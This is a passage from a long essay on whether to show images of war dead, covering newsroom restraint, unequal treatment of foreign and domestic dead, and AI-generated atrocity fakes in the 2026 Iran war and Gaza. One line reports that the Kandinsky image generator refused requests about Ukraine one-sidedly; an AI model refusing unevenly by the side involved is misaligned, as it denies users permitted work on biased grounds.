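Lyon's complaint about sanitised coverage is an old one. In 1991 Ken Jarecke photographed an Iraqi soldier who had burned to death at the wheel of his vehicle. The AP didn't transmit the picture, and at first only the London *Observer* printed it. Vincent Alabiso, an AP photo editor who took part in that decision, later said the agency should have sent it. In April 2003 Joe Klein complained in *Time* that Americans were watching a "PG-rated" war in Iraq, even though reporters were travelling with the troops.

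Squeamish editors were only part of the reason the coverage showed so little gore. James Hill, a photographer who followed the Marines towards Baghdad, said he often couldn't stop to take a picture because the convoy kept moving. William Hammond, a historian of the press in Vietnam, rejects the common belief that war coverage used to be much bloodier. He says that apart from a few famous photographs, American papers and television showed little gore from Vietnam.

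Those who favour restraint want to protect the dead, their families and the audience. They also argue, as the AP and CBS do, that people turn away from a picture that is too gruesome, so it fails to inform them. Waihiga Mwaura, a Kenyan television journalist, thinks that gory pictures also encourage terrorists' sympathisers. According to The Standard, Meaghan Looram, the *Times*'s director of photography, answered critics of the Nairobi picture by saying that avoiding such images makes debates over security and terrorism "bloodless".

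It is unclear how much distressing pictures change what people do. In 2015, newspapers published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned. A study of three newspapers in each of eight European countries found that positive humanitarian stories about migrants then became more common, but returned to their earlier level within about a week. On social media, most users switched from "migrant" to "refugee" for at least two months. Photographs can also have large effects that their publishers did not intend. Nieman Reports credits Paul Watson's 1993 pictures of a dead American soldier in the streets of Mogadishu with prompting President Clinton to withdraw US troops from Somalia. None of this is strong evidence that showing the dead improves policy, but the argument against sanitising doesn't depend on such evidence, because citizens may have a claim to know what a war is like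 even if they then do nothing.

Many American editors chose to show more when covering the war in Ukraine. On March 6, 2022, Lynsey Addario photographed a mother and two children whom Russian mortar fire had just killed as they fled towards Kyiv. The *Times* ran the picture across five of the six columns at the top of its front page. Looram said the world needed to see it, according to History News Network's *How Journalists Decide What War Photos are Too Awful to Publish*. The *New Yorker*'s editor, David Remnick, approved James Nachtwey's photographs of the dead in Bucha after a group of staff looked at them together. Editors said that the scale of the killing and Russia's distortion of the facts justified publishing pictures they might otherwise have withheld.

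Ukrainians often wanted the pictures taken. Officials bused photographers to Bucha, and survivors there begged them to photograph the bodies. The father in Kramatorsk had invited Vice News to his daughter's funeral. But photographers did not always do what relatives wanted. When a man in a hospital pulled the blanket off a wounded boy to show "what the Russians did", exposing the boy's genitals, the photographer Nora Savosnick refused to take the picture.

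### Whose dead appear

Editors do not apply restraint evenly. For *Death Makes the News* (2017), the media scholar Jessica Fishman examined more than 30 years of American press photographs and observed editors as they chose among pictures. She found that serious papers, which say they avoid showing bodies, showed them more often than tabloids did. She also found that American newspapers were more likely to show dead foreigners than dead Americans. Susan Sontag had made a similar point in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003). She wrote that Western audiences are more likely to see full-face pictures of the dead when the place is more remote or exotic, while there is a strong taboo against showing the faces of their own dead. Sontag linked this habit to the colonial practice of putting conquered peoples on display. Okoth-Obbo likewise links the Nairobi photograph to colonial postcards of Africans.

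After Benazir Bhutto was assassinated in Pakistan in 2007, many American outlets printed pictures of dismembered bodies. Rhonda Shearer, who runs the media ethics site iMediaEthics, contrasts them with the very few images of American dead that appeared after the September 11 attacks. After the Nairobi attack, Kenyan data analyst Stephen Maingi went through the *Times*'s coverage of attacks in Parkland, Thousand Oaks, Brussels and Manchester and saw no photographs of bodies. Connecticut Public (2019) notes that it is unclear whether editors had any to choose from, because American police control access to crime scenes more tightly.

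Differences in access and custom may also explain why editors show some of the dead and not others. Jacobson signed rules that restricted pictures of American casualties but, she noted, not pictures of enemy fighters or dead civilians. "Are those people less human than American or other NATO soldiers?" she asked. Andrea Bruce, who photographed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, says that people in Latin America and the Middle East are more likely to see an image of suffering as proof that a government or army did wrong. But access and custom don't fully explain the Nairobi picture. The *Times* could choose whether to run it, and the *Daily Mail*, which is not usually restrained, pixelated the faces in a similar one, as The Conversation pointed out.

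### Which tests carry over to synthetic images

If an image generator had made the picture of Bernard, the AP would have lost its main reason for publishing it, because the picture would not be a record of the war. Editors could not verify that it showed a real event, since no camera recorded the scene. They could still check the uniforms and the landscape, but that would only show whether the illustration was plausible.

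The argument from news value also fails for synthetic images. Editors defend graphic photographs by arguing that leaving them out would hide something true, but leaving out a synthetic image hides nothing. Even when the image is based on a survivor's testimony, an editor can publish the testimony without it. A teacher or a film director may have other good reasons to want a picture of the dead.

The questions about identity and family also apply to generated images wherever viewers can recognise a real person. A realistic fake of their dying son would have hurt Bernard's parents about as much as the photograph did, and the AP could not have told them that it was true. A company that runs an image generator is also less able than the AP to reduce the harm, because it can't visit the parents or wait for the funeral. Konner's advice to wait until families know suggests more caution about a war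 still being fought, in which thousands of people may be looking for someone, than about a battle from 1942.

The test of gore also applies to generated images, and more strictly. A photographer doesn't choose how bad a wound looks, but the user of an image generator does, so nobody can defend the gore as a record of what happened. Editors' usual ways of softening a picture may make a synthetic one less distressing but more deceptive. The blur and grain that made Bernard's photograph bearable would make a synthetic image look like a hurried picture from a real battlefield. Pixelating an invented face suggests that it belongs to a real person whose privacy needs protecting.

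Editors' concern for the audience applies only partly to image generators. An editor picks the page, writes the caption and adds the warning, but the company behind an image generator loses control of the image once the user has it. The company might copy the AP's looser standard for other newsrooms and allow more to professional users. But the AP knows its subscribers and can expect them to have their own standards, while the company usually has only the user's word for who they are.

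The *Times*'s question about equal treatment applies fully to image generators, and it is easier to answer there than in a newsroom. No two real attacks are alike, so editors can always point to some difference between them. A company can submit the same request twice, changing only the city or the nationality of the dead, and see whether its system responds differently. A similar test that changed only the attacker would have exposed Kandinsky's one-sided refusals of requests about Ukraine.

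A dozen editors can't spend two hours on each of the billions of images that people generate every week. People can deliberate like that only when they write the rules and review difficult examples. A safety classifier then has to apply their decisions to each request.

### Newsroom rules on synthetic images

News organisations and photographers' associations have mostly settled the question for their own work. The AP's first AI guidelines, in August 2023, prohibited staff from using generative AI to alter photographs, video or audio, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. Under guidelines revised in July 2026, AP journalists may now use AI for tasks such as translation, transcription and headlines, but a journalist must review everything it produces, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). The AP's policy on pictures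 bars photorealistic AI images and any AI image that anyone suspects of being a false depiction of reality, according to a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University guide for staff who supply images to the press.

World Press Photo, which runs a leading photojournalism contest, holds that AI tools "cannot create photographs", because a photograph captures light on a sensor or film. According to AI Directory's report on the 2026 winner, the contest rules bar synthetic images and disqualify anyone who uses AI to add or replace part of a picture. The US National Press Photographers Association's code, as quoted in Revolutions in Communication, prohibits any manipulation that could mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects. That rule would prohibit Gardner's photograph of a moved corpse about as clearly as a synthetic image of one.

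Other guidance is looser. A newsroom toolkit that Poynter (2025) described puts accuracy above aesthetics and opposes manipulating real people and events, but lets each newsroom decide whether to ban AI images or allow some with disclosure. The Society of Professional Journalists, whose voluntary code hangs in many American newsrooms, is rewriting it for the first time in 12 years. Noveck (2026) reports that AI was the main reason and that the society had a 967-word draft by September.

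Some outlets have published synthetic war images by mistake, but under these rules few honest journalists would order one on purpose. A newsroom that follows the AP's policy could not publish the image in request A, a news-style photograph of dead civilians in a current war, as news. A reporter writing about a fake that is already circulating needs that fake, not a new one. Refusing request A therefore does journalism very little harm. But some newsrooms may allow an image in the style of a painting, as in request F, as an illustration if they say how they made it.

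## How fabricated atrocity images persuade

Newsroom bans on synthetic images have little effect on social media, where most fabricated atrocity images circulate without an editor seeing them first. People believed in invented atrocities long before image generators existed, and those older cases help show what a picture adds to a false story.

### Invented atrocities before AI

In April 1917 British newspapers claimed that a giant factory on the Western Front was turning German soldiers' corpses into glycerine for shells. Germany denied the story during and after the war, as Badsey recounts in *The German Corpse Factory* (2020), and in 1925 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, accepted the denial in Parliament. It is less clear who started the story. *The corpse factory and the birth of fake news*, from the BBC, quotes a cousin of a wartime propagandist named Pollard, who remembered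 Pollard boasting that his department had launched it. The cousin wrote this down in 1970, so it is weak evidence. In the 1930s the Nazis cited the story as proof that the British had lied about Germany, and the historians Joachim Neander and Randal Marlin say that such inventions made people slower to believe the first reports of the Holocaust.

The Kuwaiti incubator story of 1990 was immediately useful to Kuwait's exiled government, which wanted Western countries to use force to drive out the Iraqis, who had invaded in August. The government supplied about 95% of the funding for Citizens for a Free Kuwait, a lobbying group that hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On October 10 a 15-year-old girl who gave only the name Nayirah told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them "on the cold floor to die". In November,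 two days before the United Nations Security Council authorised war, a man who introduced himself to the Council as a surgeon said he had buried 40 such babies himself.

The 1992 Middle East Watch report *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* describes how investigators disproved the story. The group, part of Human Rights Watch, sent a team to Kuwait's hospitals in March 1991, just after the war. At the Maternity Hospital, where most of the deaths had supposedly happened, every incubator was still there. One cemetery's records had a suspicious entry showing 30 infants buried on August 24, but 19 of them had died before the invasion. An anonymous witness had put the deaths at 312, although the whole country had only about 200 incubators. The surgeon turned out to be an orthodontist who didn't know where the babies had come from, and Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington.

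By then, President George Bush had repeated the story for months, several US senators had cited it in support of the resolution for war, and some Australian senators had reportedly changed their minds because of it. Politicians often cite whatever supports a decision they have already made, so nobody can say how many votes the story changed. But it is still among the best evidence that an invented atrocity can affect a decision to go to war.

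In July 2014 Russia's state-owned Channel One interviewed a woman who said that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a three-year-old boy in a square in Sloviansk, a city they had just retaken from pro-Russian insurgents. The Moscow Times' *Russian State TV Says Ukraine Crucifixion Report Possibly 'Sick Fantasy'* (2014) notes that she seemed unsure of the city's layout and that nobody verified her identity. A reporter for the Russian channel TV Rain had reached Sloviansk the day after the Ukrainian army did. According to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, he saw crowds hurrying to the central square because they had heard, without mobile phone service, that trucks had arrived. He reasoned that nobody could have hidden a crucifixion in a city where news travelled like that. In December the journalist Ksenia Sobchak raised the story at Vladimir Putin's press conference and called it "hate-mongering".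 According to the Ukrainian Institute of Mass Information, a Channel One anchor then admitted that the channel had no evidence but did not apologise.

The Kuwaiti and Russian stories had no photograph of the crime. They relied on witnesses, and people discredited them by questioning those witnesses and visiting the place. A synthetic image has no witness to question, and the person who posts it can claim, often truthfully, to have found it online.

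Real cruelty made the Kuwaiti story easier to believe. Iraqi forces killed hundreds of people unlawfully in Kuwait, so the claim about babies resembled other reports of atrocities that were largely true. Iraq also let no independent investigators in. Middle East Watch thought the false story had drawn attention away from the real killings.

Propagandists have long put new captions on old pictures, and the method is still common. In 2014 Russian outlets presented photographs and video from earlier conflicts as scenes from Ukraine, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, people shared a video of soldiers' coffins and claimed it showed the first American dead. The video came from a military ceremony in June 2011, according to Associated Press' *Misrepresented images spread after US and Israel strike Iran* (2026). Others passed off footage of a 2015 explosion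 in the Chinese port of Tianjin as a scene from the war. As PolitiFact (2026) explains, anyone can put an old picture or video frame into a reverse-image search and find the earlier copy. That search finds no earlier original of a newly generated image, because none exists. People who use a generator also don't have to find a photograph that fits the city, the season and the accusation.

### From a real strike to a false picture

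On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026). Fact-checkers later traced one AI-generated image of the aftermath through most of the stages by which people come to believe such images.

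An account on X appears to have been the first to publish the image, on March 3. It showed mourners bending over rows of bodies in white shrouds with portraits of girls on them. The same day, another account posted it with the caption "165 coffins of schoolgirls being buried today", which presented the picture as news of a particular funeral, with a number and a date. The image then spread widely, and Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, was among those who shared it as a picture of parents burying their children, according to the British fact-checkers Full Fact. The first account later wrote that it had shared the image "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy".

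Malashenko (2026), in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*, lists signs that the image was fabricated. Two mourners' hands merged into a shape unlike any hand. One woman's face glowed red from below with no lamp or candle near her, and two of the girls in the front rows were nearly identical. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that several portraits in the middle of the picture were featureless smears and that bodies farther back had more portraits on them. News organisations had also published real photographs of the funeral, which showed a different setting.

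If the first account told the truth about its motive, the picture could have spread without anyone intending to lie about the deaths. One person wanted a symbol, and others may have mistaken it for a photograph. Viewers who trusted the picture were wrong about the scene, but the children had really died, so the deception was much milder than the incubator story. Still, despite the maker's good intentions, the picture became a fabricated atrocity image within a day, and exposing it helped people who wanted to deny the strike.

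Governments make such pictures too. On the day of the strike, Iran's embassy in Austria posted an image of a child's backpack covered in blood and linked it to Minab. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Google's own detector identified the image as made with Google AI. The picture shows no body, but anyone who has heard about the school will imagine the child. Whoever generated it could have done so without mentioning the city, the war or the dead in the prompt.

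A synthetic image can also prepare people to accept a killing. The day before the Minab strike, an image circulated that appeared to show military equipment at a school in Isfahan, another Iranian city. The image showed no injury or death. It still had a visible Google Gemini mark, and the school and fact-checkers confirmed that it was fabricated. According to Briefly's summary of an article in *The Atlantic*, the image primed audiences to see the school in Minab as a legitimate target. That is plausible, particularly since the Minab school stood on the grounds of a naval barracks, but nobody seems to have measured whether people who saw the Isfahan image judged the strike differently.

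Some people who spread fakes support neither side in the war. X pays users based on how many people see their posts, which Brookings (2026) calls a direct incentive to post sensational material. Tuquero (2026) reports for PolitiFact that Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, saw accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, apparently for money.

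A picture can affect viewers who only glance at it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the publication Indicator Media, told the Reuters Institute that synthetic images mislead most when they appear among real ones. People who could spot a fake if they looked closely usually scroll past it and keep a quick impression. The funeral picture fits this account well, since its glitches are obvious when enlarged and circled in red but easy to miss on a phone.

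A picture of bodies also seldom shows who killed them. The *Los Angeles Times* faced this problem in 2003 with its photograph of two dead children in an Iraqi morgue, and synthetic images have the same problem. A generated picture of bodies in a ruined street can evoke grief, but viewers learn from the caption whom to blame, so opposing sides could use the same picture.

### How fakes reached newsrooms

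Fakes from an Iranian agency called SalamPix also reached the public through professional news organisations in 2026. SalamPix supplied pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them to the databases of agencies in Germany and the Netherlands, and from there they reached newsrooms. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reconstructs the affair for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), which had used some of the pictures.

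In early March ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographts because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. The Dutch broadcaster RTL found that it had published three of the fakes. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI* reports that *Der Spiegel*, a German weekly, then acknowledged publishing one and asked the forensics company Neuramancer to analyse five suspicious cases. *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Stern* and the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk were also among the German outlets affected.

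Each organisation had relied on the one before it. As Kaptur describes it, the first agency vouches for the photographer, the second agency vouches for the first, and the outlet vouches for the agency. German law encourages this by generally allowing the media to treat agency material as authentic. The volume also leaves outlets little choice, since agencies were sending DW an average of 140,000 images a day in 2026. But such a chain can pass along a fake as easily as a real photograph, because each added name makes the picture look more thoroughly checked even though nobody may have checked it.

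One of the DW fakes showed yellow cars in a Tehran street with smoke rising behind the buildings, supposedly after a missile strike. The writing on a wall was gibberish, and windows that should have been straight bulged. Another showed a man in black with a gun, captioned as security forces "opening fire to suppress protesters" in Tehran on January 8, 2026. His shoes didn't match and part of his hand was missing. DW also found a fake of a protest in Mahabad in November 2022 that nobody had caught in more than three years, even though the fingers in it looked like wood.

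It is unclear whom these pictures served. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that an Iranian photographer admitted to feeding unlabelled images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards into the supply chain. That suggests state propaganda, but the picture of the gunman implies that the Iranian state was shooting its own people, and the Guards would seem to have little reason to want that in European newspapers. An agency may simply have been filling orders for dramatic pictures from a country that foreign photographers could hardly enter.

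The SalamPix affair shows that professional checks can fail for years, even when the mistakes in a picture are visible on enlargement. None of the SalamPix pictures that DW analysed shows a corpse. A photorealistic picture of the dead could presumably have passed the same checks, although an editor might have examined it more closely because of its subject.

### Real photographs that AI "enhanced"

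Other misleading pictures from the war began as genuine photographs. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes several that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP examined. One, which media outlets published, shows an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man moments after parachuting from his jet. The event was real. Kuwait had shot down three American warplanes by mistake, a video showed the same scene, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. But the pilot in the picture had only four fingers on each hand, and the file contained Google's invisible AI watermark, which would normally be enough to conclude that the picture was fabricated. AFP then found a blurry version on Telegram that matched the sharp one exactly and appeared to be the original. Someone had probably asked an AI system to sharpen it, and the system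 filled in a face and hands.

A picture of a fire near the airport in Erbil, Iraq, had been changed more. The original showed a far smaller fire, less smoke and duller colours. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that "even little changes can end up telling a very different story".

The case closest to war deaths comes from Minneapolis, where federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in January 2026. Someone used AI to enhance a grainy frame from a genuine video of the shooting, which shows Pretti falling to his knees while an officer holds a gun to his head. Pretti had a phone in his hand, but some viewers saw a weapon in the enhanced version. Small invented details therefore changed the apparent answer to the most important question, whether Pretti had threatened anyone.

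The same thing could easily happen with a photograph from a war. A user who uploads a blurred picture of a dead man in a street and asks for a sharper one may only want to see it better. But the generator has no information about what the blur conceals, so it may add something that looks like a rifle to a picture of a civilian. It may also give him an invented face or, worse, the face of another real person. The request sounds more innocent than a request for an invented massacre, and the result is harder to expose because a fact-checker could confirm the place, date and event without discovering that the generator added the rifle.

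### How many of the fakes show deaths

In two weeks, the *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war with Iran (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). People had seen them millions of times on social networks and countless more times in private messages. By March 4, five days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought it might already have set a record for the number of viral AI fakes in a conflict.

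Nobody appears to have counted how many of these fakes show deaths, but the descriptions suggest that most do not. The *Times* lists fake images of explosions, attacked streets, protesting soldiers, terrified people in Tel Aviv, burning American ships and Iranians mourning their dead. Only the mourners come close to a depiction of death. *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) adds a video of American soldiers in Iranian captivity. The analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the fakes favoured Iran, and the media researcher Marc Owen Jones told the *Times* that their aim was to exaggerate Iran's military strength and the damage to America's allies. Images of a burning aircraft carrier serve that aim better than images of dead children.

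A few fakes did show a body. *Information Manipulation During the Early Days of the War* (2026), by the Persian-language fact-checkers Factnameh, describes images circulated on March 1 that supposedly showed rescuers recovering the corpse of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, from rubble. Khamenei had died in an attack the day before, and nobody had released a photograph of his body. In the version the Associated Press examined, four men in hard hats shine torches on a trapped body whose face is blurred, so viewers could not compare it with Khamenei's.

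The small number of bodies has at least two possible explanations. Propagandists may prefer explosions, or they may want corpses but find that the generators refuse to make them, in which case the companies' rules partly explain the pattern. The published counts can't distinguish between these explanations because they record what circulated, not what people requested. Only the companies know how many requests for war dead they received in those two weeks.

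The total may also be smaller than it sounds. Brookings found that more than 5,000 Community Notes, the corrections X users attach to posts, had mentioned AI since the war began. Such notes rose from 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 US election to about 7% to 8% in early 2026, so more than nine in ten notes still didn't mention AI. These figures are also only a rough guide to the number of fakes, since users can label a genuine photograph "AI-generated" and can miss a good forgery.

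### Gaza and Sudan

Millions of people saw AI-generated images of casualties earlier in the war in Gaza, and some users posted them with false claims about who was responsible for the civilian deaths (Iyer, 2024, *Assessing AI and the Future of Armed Conflict*). Iyer calls the images a distraction from the many deaths that did occur. In December 2023, Iranian hackers took over television streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada and broadcast a report by an AI-generated newsreader, which claimed to show Palestinian injuries and deaths. The synthetic part was the newsreader vouching for the pictures, so the broadcast used AI for the older method of presenting a false witness.

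AI-manipulated propaganda began to circulate in Sudan after the civil war started in 2023, Alimardani and Rigot write for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The best-known early example was a set of "leaked recordings" on TikTok that used a cloned voice of the former president, Omar al-Bashir. Much less is known about synthetic images of Sudan's dead, including any that followed the fall of the city of El Fasher in October 2025, when the Rapid Support Forces, one side in the war, killed many civilians. This may be more because few fact-checkers work on Sudan than because there are few fakes. Comparison with real photographs exposed the fake funeral in Minab within days, but a false picture from a place with little independent reporting is likely to last longer because there are fewer real photographs to compare it with.

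### What viewers believe and what they do next

People did poorly in the detection experiments by Li and colleagues and by Pavão, even though they were told to look for fakes. Someone who comes across a fake image of a funeral while scrolling through social media has had no such warning, so people are probably even worse at spotting fakes in everyday life.

People may not always be this bad at spotting fakes. A war image usually appears with replies, corrections and rival pictures, which participants in an experiment do not have. People are also much better at identifying synthetic portraits, so accuracy depends a good deal on the subject. None of these studies gives a separate figure for pictures of the war dead, for which detection could be better or worse. Viewers might inspect a corpse more sceptically because so much depends on whether it is real, or they might look away before noticing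 errors in the hands.

Besides fooling people, propagandists want a picture to make them angry, get them to share it, and perhaps lead them to support retaliation. No published experiment seems to have tested whether synthetic images of the war dead have any of these effects. The millions of views in the *Times* count measure exposure, and some of those viewers will have laughed at the fake or reported it. The evidence on real photographs is a loose guide at best. For instance, the sympathy that the genuine pictures of Alan Kurdi aroused in newspapers soon faded. A picture that identifies a killer might produce longer-lasting anger, but it might not.

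A 2024 report by the human rights organisation WITNESS, which Iyer summarises, suggests that fakes could also work through "plausible believability", people's tendency to accept realistic media that fits what they already think. If so, a fabricated atrocity image would convert few opponents and mostly reinforce what supporters already believe, making it less powerful than many people fear, but not harmless. The incubator story probably persuaded few admirers of Iraq, but it worked on people who already thought badly of the Iraqi army and were unsure whether to fight it.

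A useful experiment would give randomly assigned groups the same false report of a massacre, either as text alone, with a synthetic image, or with an old photograph under a false caption. Researchers would measure belief, anger, willingness to share and support for a military response, then correct the report and measure again a week later. The difference between the text and synthetic-image groups would show how much the image adds to the report's effect. Since a propagandist who is refused by an image generator can still use an old photograph, comparing the two image groups would show how much the refusal achieves. Measuring again after the correction matters because people may stay angry even when they no longer believe the report.

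Such a study would be awkward to run because researchers would have to fabricate atrocity images and show them to people, some of whom might have relatives in the war. A participant could also save a picture and post it. Using a war between fictional countries would avoid most of these problems, but participants would have no loyalty to either side, and such loyalties are probably much of the reason these images persuade people.

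## How synthetic images help deny real deaths

Fakes can make people believe in deaths that never happened, and they can also help people deny real ones. In 2018, when convincing fake video was still new, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this second advantage the liar's dividend. They warned that dismissing a real recording as fake would become more effective as the public learned about convincing fakes, because it works only on people who know that such fakes exist.

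In war, people exploit the existence of synthetic images to deny real deaths in at least three ways. They call a genuine picture fake, make a fake that shows real victims as actors, or fake a picture of a real killing, which discredits the genuine evidence once someone exposes the fake.

### Calling a real picture fake

On March 3, 2026, three days after the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic, as Alimardani and Rigot recount. AP (2026) reported that drone footage of the same burial ground showed workers laying out a grid of tiny, identical, unmarked graves. People have learned to expect such repetition from AI images, which may have made the accusation easier to believe.

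Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, gives the best documented count in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. It spent months identifying 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media first settled on 168, but in April state television lowered the figure to 155, including 73 boys and 47 girls, according to Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026). Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* reports that Araghchi had written that the graves were for "more than 160 innocent young girls". Although his photograph was genuine, the error in his caption gave doubters a real mistake to point to.

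US President Donald Trump also suggested that evidence from Minab might be fake. On July 14, a Fox News reporter asked him about photographs of fragments that appeared to come from American Tomahawk missiles. Trump agreed that a mistake or old intelligence might explain the strike, but said it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated", according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. Zhang (2026) points out in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that the US military's own investigators had by then found that American forces were probably responsible. Trump did not claim that the images were fake, but he predicted that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

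Some accusers offer what looks like scientific proof. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on March 1, an X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of news photographs by Erfan Kouchari, along with verdicts from two chatbots, and concluded that the pictures were very likely AI-generated. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026), two specialists said the heatmaps did not look like the output of real forensic tools, and one of them thought AI had made them. Kouchari posted his originals beside the edited versions, although he wrote that no proof would satisfy these critics. He later deleted the post. A second photographer had taken pictures of the same place from another position seconds after Kouchari, which should have settled whether his photographs were real.

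Checks supported Kouchari's pictures, though viewers had some reason to want them checked. He worked for a news outlet linked to the Iranian state, and the pictures reached Western newspapers through Abaca, the French agency that had also passed on SalamPix's fakes.

Some accusations of fakery are sincere. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes the case of Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money to feed his family. In May 2025 he posted a photograph of himself and asked for help. Users on Bluesky noticed the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on his blanket and decided that scammers had generated the image with AI. Garbled lettering is a common sign of a synthetic image, but cheap textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. Ismail spent hours trying to prove that he was real. His accusers were roughly following the usual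 advice for spotting fakes, which is the danger Chesney and Citron foresaw.

Critics of Israel have made the same mistake. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering as they queued for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid organisation backed by Israel and the United States. The foundation used the video to suggest that Palestinians welcomed its presence. Many people called the video AI-generated, but the forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot think the critics were right to distrust the foundation but wrong to call the video AI-generated.

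### Making real victims look staged

In April 2024 unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The altered picture circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an investigator who works with publicly available material, traced it to the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

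The edit worked only if viewers noticed the mistake, which would make most fakes fail. A company that judged the edit by how well it might deceive people would probably have thought it absurd and not very dangerous. The edit also harmed the patient directly, by turning his real injury into evidence that he was not real.

In November 2026, an AI-generated image made it look as if journalists had staged suffering in Gaza. Heavy rain had flooded thousands of tents there, and a collapsing sand dune had killed three children and their pregnant mother in one of them, according to UNICEF. The image showed a film crew around children in an artificial pool of muddy water, and it could mislead people only if they took it for a real photo. In *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, Driver traced it to an Israel-based Facebook account that had posted it on November 14, labelled as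 AI content. Two days later, another post presented it as a reason to distrust the mainstream media and described it as "verified as genuine and not AI".

Google's detector found an invisible watermark showing that someone had made or edited the picture with OpenAI's software. One of the cameras in the picture displayed a different scene from the one in front of it. These clues helped a fact-checker, but people who saw the second post had been told that someone had already checked.

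The flood picture shows nobody dead or hurt, so a rule against images of war deaths would not block it. Companies that want to stop this kind of denial would have to look for pictures that portray disaster victims as actors, and some of those will be stills for an honest film about film-making.

### Faking a killing that really happened

In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted on X an image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran. He said it showed the massacres of January, when Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* concluded that the image was very likely AI-generated. Its shop signs made no sense in Persian, and a broom in the foreground merged into a hose.

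The massacres were real, and similar scenes did take place. A woman in Tehran, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Shahla for her safety, watched crews wash protesters' blood from the streets of her neighbourhood. She took no pictures because security forces were nearby, and checkpoint guards were detaining people with protest footage on their phones. WITNESS, where Alimardani works, received photographs of blood on a pavement in the city of Shiraz. They show only the ground, because raising the phone higher would have risked attracting attention. The synthetic image showed the kind of complete scene that people in Iran could not safely photograph.

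Alimardani and Rigot argue that Yakoby wanted to strengthen the case for war on Iran, but that the fake, once exposed, helped the Iranian government argue that all evidence of the massacres was suspect. They give no example of an official using the image in this way, but France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) documents a similar case. A widely shared image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue, at Kahrizak, turned out to be AI-generated. Supporters of the government then used it to cast doubt on a real photograph of a woman in the morgue's courtyard. France 24 confirmed that the scene in the photograph was real by comparing it with genuine videos, some filmed in the same courtyard.

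The synthetic picture of the Minab funeral carried the same risk for the opposite side, even though whoever first posted it apparently meant it only as a symbol.

A photorealistic AI-generated picture of a killing can do harm even when the killing really happened, because the picture is still not a record of it. Exposing a fake picture of an invented killing corrects a false belief, but exposing a fake picture of a real one may lead people to doubt that it happened, particularly where genuine photographs are few and dangerous to take. A rule that allowed war-death images whenever a web search confirmed the event would not prevent this harm, and it would have allowed the images of bloody streets in Tehran.

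AI enhancement can also make real people look invented. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* concerns eight detained women whose cases Trump publicised with AI-enhanced pictures. Only one, Bita Hemmati, had a confirmed death sentence, but several others were in serious danger. Among them was Mahboubeh Shabani, who faced a charge that can carry the death penalty, for ferrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle. Exaggerated claims and artificial-looking faces made it harder for her defenders to convince people that her story was true.

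A fake image may bring attention to a massacre the world is ignoring, as people who share such images might argue. Nobody has measured whether that attention does more good than the later exposure of the fake does harm. A drawing can also bring attention, and showing that it isn't a photograph doesn't discredit it.

### Experiments on politicians who claim "fake"

The best experimental evidence comes from five online survey experiments that the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an offensive remark by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. None of the four held or was seeking office. Some participants read about the remark, and in two of the experiments others watched it on video.

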